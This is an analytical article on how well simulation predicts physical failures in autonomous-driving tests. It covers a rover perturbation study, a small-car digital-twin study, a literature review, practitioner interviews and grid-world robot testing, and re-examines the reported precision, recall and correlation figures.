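Each physical run requires someone to set up the rover, watch its battery and reset it afterwards, so Sohail and colleagues chose 60 of the 600 patterns. Thirty had made the rover fail in simulation: ten with the shortest time to failure, ten with an intermediate time and ten with the longest. The other 30 had been safe in simulation, ten each with a low, intermediate and high number of altered pixels.

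Each pattern was tested once on the physical rover. After every recharge or reconnection, the rover had to complete two laps without noise before testing continued, so a flat battery or loose connection is less likely to have caused the failures.

The researchers compared each physical run with both simulated runs of the same pattern, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Rover left the physical track | Rover stayed on the physical track |
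|---|---|---|
| Left the simulated track | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the simulated track | 28 | 31 |

Precision was 58/61, or 0.95, and recall was 58/86, or 0.67. The 28 cases of false confidence are comparisons, though the paper describes them as 28 perturbations. Each pattern appears in two comparisons, so the 28 cases come from between 14 and 28 patterns.

Simulation's precision of 0.95 is less impressive given that 43 of the 60 patterns made the physical rover fail, so a tester who picked patterns at random would already have a precision of 0.72. The improvement is still useful when each physical run takes so much work.

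Recall depends heavily on the choice of patterns. Among comparisons that were safe in simulation, 28 of 59, or 47%, failed physically. Suppose this rate and the 95% for simulated failures stay the same while the mix of patterns changes:

| Share of patterns that fail in simulation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 51%, as in the physical tests | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 70%, roughly as in all 600 patterns | 0.95 | 0.82 |
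| 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Milder disturbances would probably change both rates too, so the last row is only an illustration. But the reported recall of 0.67 depends on the decision to test equal numbers of safe and failing patterns, so it is not a fixed property of the simulator. The 47% is more useful to a developer because it estimates how often a pattern that looked safe in simulation fails physically. That estimate is imprecise, however. If 14 of 30 such patterns failed physically, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 66%.

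The tracks also differed in shape: the simulated one was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different layouts to test whether the patterns would work on more than one. They suggest that friction, lighting and sensor noise may explain the cases of false confidence, but the tighter turns could explain them too. The definition of failure also differed. In simulation, the rover failed if its centre was too far from the middle of the road. On the physical track, it failed if both front wheels crossed the line and the line was out of the camera's view. Measuring the reality gap itself would require the same track layout and definition of failure in simulation and on the physical track.

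For 27 patterns that caused failures in both settings, the researchers compared the time to failure. The correlation was 0.617, so patterns that caused early failures in simulation tended to do so on the physical rover. If the times roughly follow a bell curve, this correlation implies that in about 71% of pairs, the pattern that causes failure sooner in simulation also does so on the rover. Simulation can therefore serve as a rough guide to which patterns to run first.

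This result is less certain than the paper suggests. Its p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to 58 pairs of times rather than 27, so the calculation apparently counted most patterns twice. With 27 patterns, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.31 to 0.81. Choosing the patterns with the shortest and longest simulated times also tends to produce a higher correlation than choosing at random.

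### A small car and its digital twin

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) kept the track the same and varied how much of the test was physical. They used a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle with a camera and depth sensor, on a 4 × 4 m indoor track with obstacles. They also built a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings, and used motion-capture cameras to match the virtual car's position to the physical car's.

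| Testing mode | What moves | What the driving system receives |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Simulated car | Simulated sensor data |
| Vehicle in the loop | Physical car | Simulated sensor data |
| Mixed reality | Physical car | Real sensor data with virtual objects added |
| Physical test | Physical car | Real sensor data |

The experiments covered two driving systems. One is a neural network, trained on 50 laps of the physical track, that converts camera images directly into driving commands. The other is a modular system that groups the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, plans a path around them and then works out the steering and speed.

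Both systems completed every run in all four modes when the obstacles stood on straight sections. The researchers then placed one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. They also tried a second room with a different track and an unfamiliar background. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure.

| Driving system and course | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Physical test |
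|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, second room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the course with obstacles near a bend, the same simulator overstated the neural network's failures and understated the modular system's. A developer therefore can't measure a simulator's accuracy with one driving system and assume it holds for another. Even for the neural network, the error reversed when the car moved to the second room.

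### Why the failures did not transfer

The false alarms near the bend came from the simulated images. The neural network still failed when the physical car drove with simulated images, so the simulated car's movement can't have been the only cause. With mixed images, which combined real images and virtual obstacles, the network succeeded every time. On an image similarity measure where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and the mixed images scored 0.93.

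Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the simulated images were too unlike the network's training images. That can't fully explain the failure, because the network completed the easier course and the second room using simulated images. The unfamiliar images probably made its steering worse, and only the obstacles near the bend were difficult enough for worse steering to cause a failure.

In the second room, the real background was new to the network, and the car left the track in all three runs. This weakness probably did not appear in simulation because the simulator did not reproduce the change in background. The modular system had no trouble there, since its depth sensor doesn't depend on the colour of the floor or what is on the walls.

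To find out why the modular system failed near the bend, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The physical car then completed all eight runs, so the planning and steering worked and the fault was in detecting the obstacles. With physical sensor data, the system detected them too late, but with simulated data it detected them in time to avoid them. This is the best evidence of cause in the study, because only one part of the system changed. The same test was not possible for the neural network, which has no separate detection stage.

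Failure counts can also make two testing modes look more alike than they are. With vehicle in the loop, the modular system failed in two of eight runs, which was closer to the physical result than software in the loop was. But it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the physical test. In mixed reality, it had two collisions and two lane departures, as in the physical test, and the collisions happened in the same place. These similarities are much better evidence of agreement than the matching total. Eight runs are too few to show that the failure rates are equal, since four failures in eight are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

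The simulated car also moved differently from the physical one. Given the same commands, its left turns had a radius 0.81 m smaller than the physical car's 1.79 m. The error on right turns was only 0.16 m, possibly because the developers had tuned the digital twin on right turns. The paper's figures for driving straight contradict each other. According to them, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one over the same three seconds, but at an average speed 70% lower. The paper also reports that vehicle in the loop removed over 90% of the difference in the cars' paths, as expected, because that mode uses the physical car.

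Mixed reality has a similar advantage, since everything except the added objects is real. It keeps the car from hitting physical obstacles, but it still needs a vehicle, a track and a tracking system. The virtual obstacles can also appear in the wrong place. On a measure of how well the outlines of virtual and real obstacles overlapped, where 1 is a perfect match, a single obstacle 120 cm away scored 0.90, but two obstacles 160 cm away scored 0.29.

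Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest finding failures in simulation and replaying them with vehicle-in-the-loop or mixed-reality testing. This would have exposed the neural network's false alarms near the bend but missed every failure of the modular system, because none of those failures occurred in simulation. A tester also needs to replay some scenarios that were safe in simulation, preferably a random sample.

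### From small vehicles to full-size ones

A small car has real sensors and motors, and a crash does little damage, but a result on a small car may not hold for a full-size one. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that their car may not reproduce a full-size car's suspension and mass distribution. They expect similar problems on full-size vehicles, though to a different degree, but did not test this.

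The effect of delays, for example, changes with size. The small car averaged about 0.6 m/s in the straight-line tests and received a new command about every 50 milliseconds, so it moved 3 cm between commands. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m in the same time. Enlarging the small car and its track tenfold would turn the 3 cm into only 30 cm, so the small car understates the effect of the delay by a factor of five. Stopping distance differs even more because it grows with the square of the speed. A vehicle going 50 times as fast needs 2,500 times the distance if it brakes equally hard.

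A developer who finds a failure in the simulation of a small car therefore needs to check whether it occurs on the small physical car, and whether it also occurs on a full-size vehicle, before applying the finding to the full-size vehicle. High precision in the rover tests is evidence only for the first, and only for that rover.

Testing a full-size vehicle directly avoids the intermediate step. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues searched for scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real car on a test track. They compared the paths the car took as well as its collisions, according to the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The 2026 tests of a commercial truck planner were run only in simulation.

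Physical tests are too slow to rely on for finding rare failures, but a tester can use them to check the simulator. Suppose the tester draws about 300 scenarios at random from those that were safe in simulation, and the real vehicle completes them all without a failure. By the rule of three, the tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 scenarios that are safe in simulation fail on the real vehicle. At ten minutes per run, this takes 50 hours on the track. The result applies only to the kinds of scenario in the set the tester drew from.

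Paired runs can also correct a simulated failure rate, just as detailed runs can correct a rate from a simpler simulator. In the rover's 120 comparisons, the simulated failure rate was 51%. Adding 23 percentage points for false confidence and subtracting 2.5 for false alarms gives the physical rate of 72%. Neither rate applies to normal use, because the researchers chose the patterns.

### How much physical evidence exists

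For their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work since 2018 that measures or tries to reduce the reality gap in tests of driving systems. They selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications.

| Feature of the study | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Tries to reduce the reality gap | 179 |
| Compares simulation and reality directly | 132 |
| Reports no physical equipment | 91 |
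| Uses a full-size vehicle | 76 |
| Measures collisions or another safety outcome | 34 |
| Uses a small vehicle or robot | 9 |
| Asks whether a small vehicle can stand in for a full-size one | 1 |

The 132 direct comparisons provide less evidence than they seem to, because many of them don't compare test results. A study can, for example, compare simulated camera images with recorded ones without driving a car. This shows whether the images look alike, but not whether a car would crash, because a recording doesn't change when the car steers differently. Studies that use a full-size vehicle don't always compare failures either, since some use it only to collect data.

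The review didn't count how many studies trace a difference in the simulator through the car's behaviour to a changed test result. The small-car study traced such a difference for its modular system by bypassing the depth sensor. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of safe and failed results, as the rover study does. These would be hard to assemble from existing work because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material.

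The review covers only peer-reviewed publications in English, and companies may have much more unpublished evidence. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test driving systems at nine companies in six countries. Eight described tests that range from computer models through actual software and hardware to whole vehicles. Companies use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for dangerous ones. Proving grounds add real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that nobody thought to simulate.

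The interviewees don't treat these as a fixed sequence, and they may go back to simulation when the software or the scenarios change. They choose a test environment partly by what it can reveal. Software simulation may be enough to check some functions, but it can't expose a hardware failure or a communication delay. Physical tests also require preparation. One interviewee at a testing company described fitting vehicles with cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read the vehicles' internal signals before any test could begin.

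Song and colleagues list simulation accuracy among the recurring limits on practitioners' confidence in their tests. Their interviews are useful evidence of how companies work, but they don't show how often simulated and physical results disagree. Seven of the nine interviewees were known to the researchers or came through earlier collaborations, and most of their companies were large, so the group may not be typical of the industry.

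### Grid worlds and physical robots

None of these physical studies started from a grid world, and direct comparisons between a grid and a physical robot are scarce. The rover and small-car studies tested simulators that produce camera images and model vehicle motion. In the small-car study, the failures that didn't transfer came mainly from perception, which a simple grid leaves out. The rover's precision of 0.95 is therefore no reason to expect that 95% of collisions in a grid would also happen between two physical robots.

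A grid world would be fairly simple to test physically. Two small robots could move between squares marked on a floor, following the same rules as the simulated agents. In 30 runs of the three-cell corridor, the best adversary would cause about 15 collisions if each of the agent's moves succeeds with probability 0.7, and about six if the probability is 0.9. Even a short trial could therefore show whether the simulation's slip probability was badly wrong for the agent's robot.

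Other errors come from the rules of the grid, and no choice of probabilities can correct them. Two agents in neighbouring cells can swap places without a collision in Corso and Kochenderfer's grid, but two robots that tried this would collide head-on, so tests on the grid would always miss this failure. Physical robots also don't start and finish their moves at exactly the same moment, and the order of moves made a large difference in the corridor. A tester who knows about these differences can count swaps as collisions and model the delay between moves. Watching the robots is a good way to find such differences.
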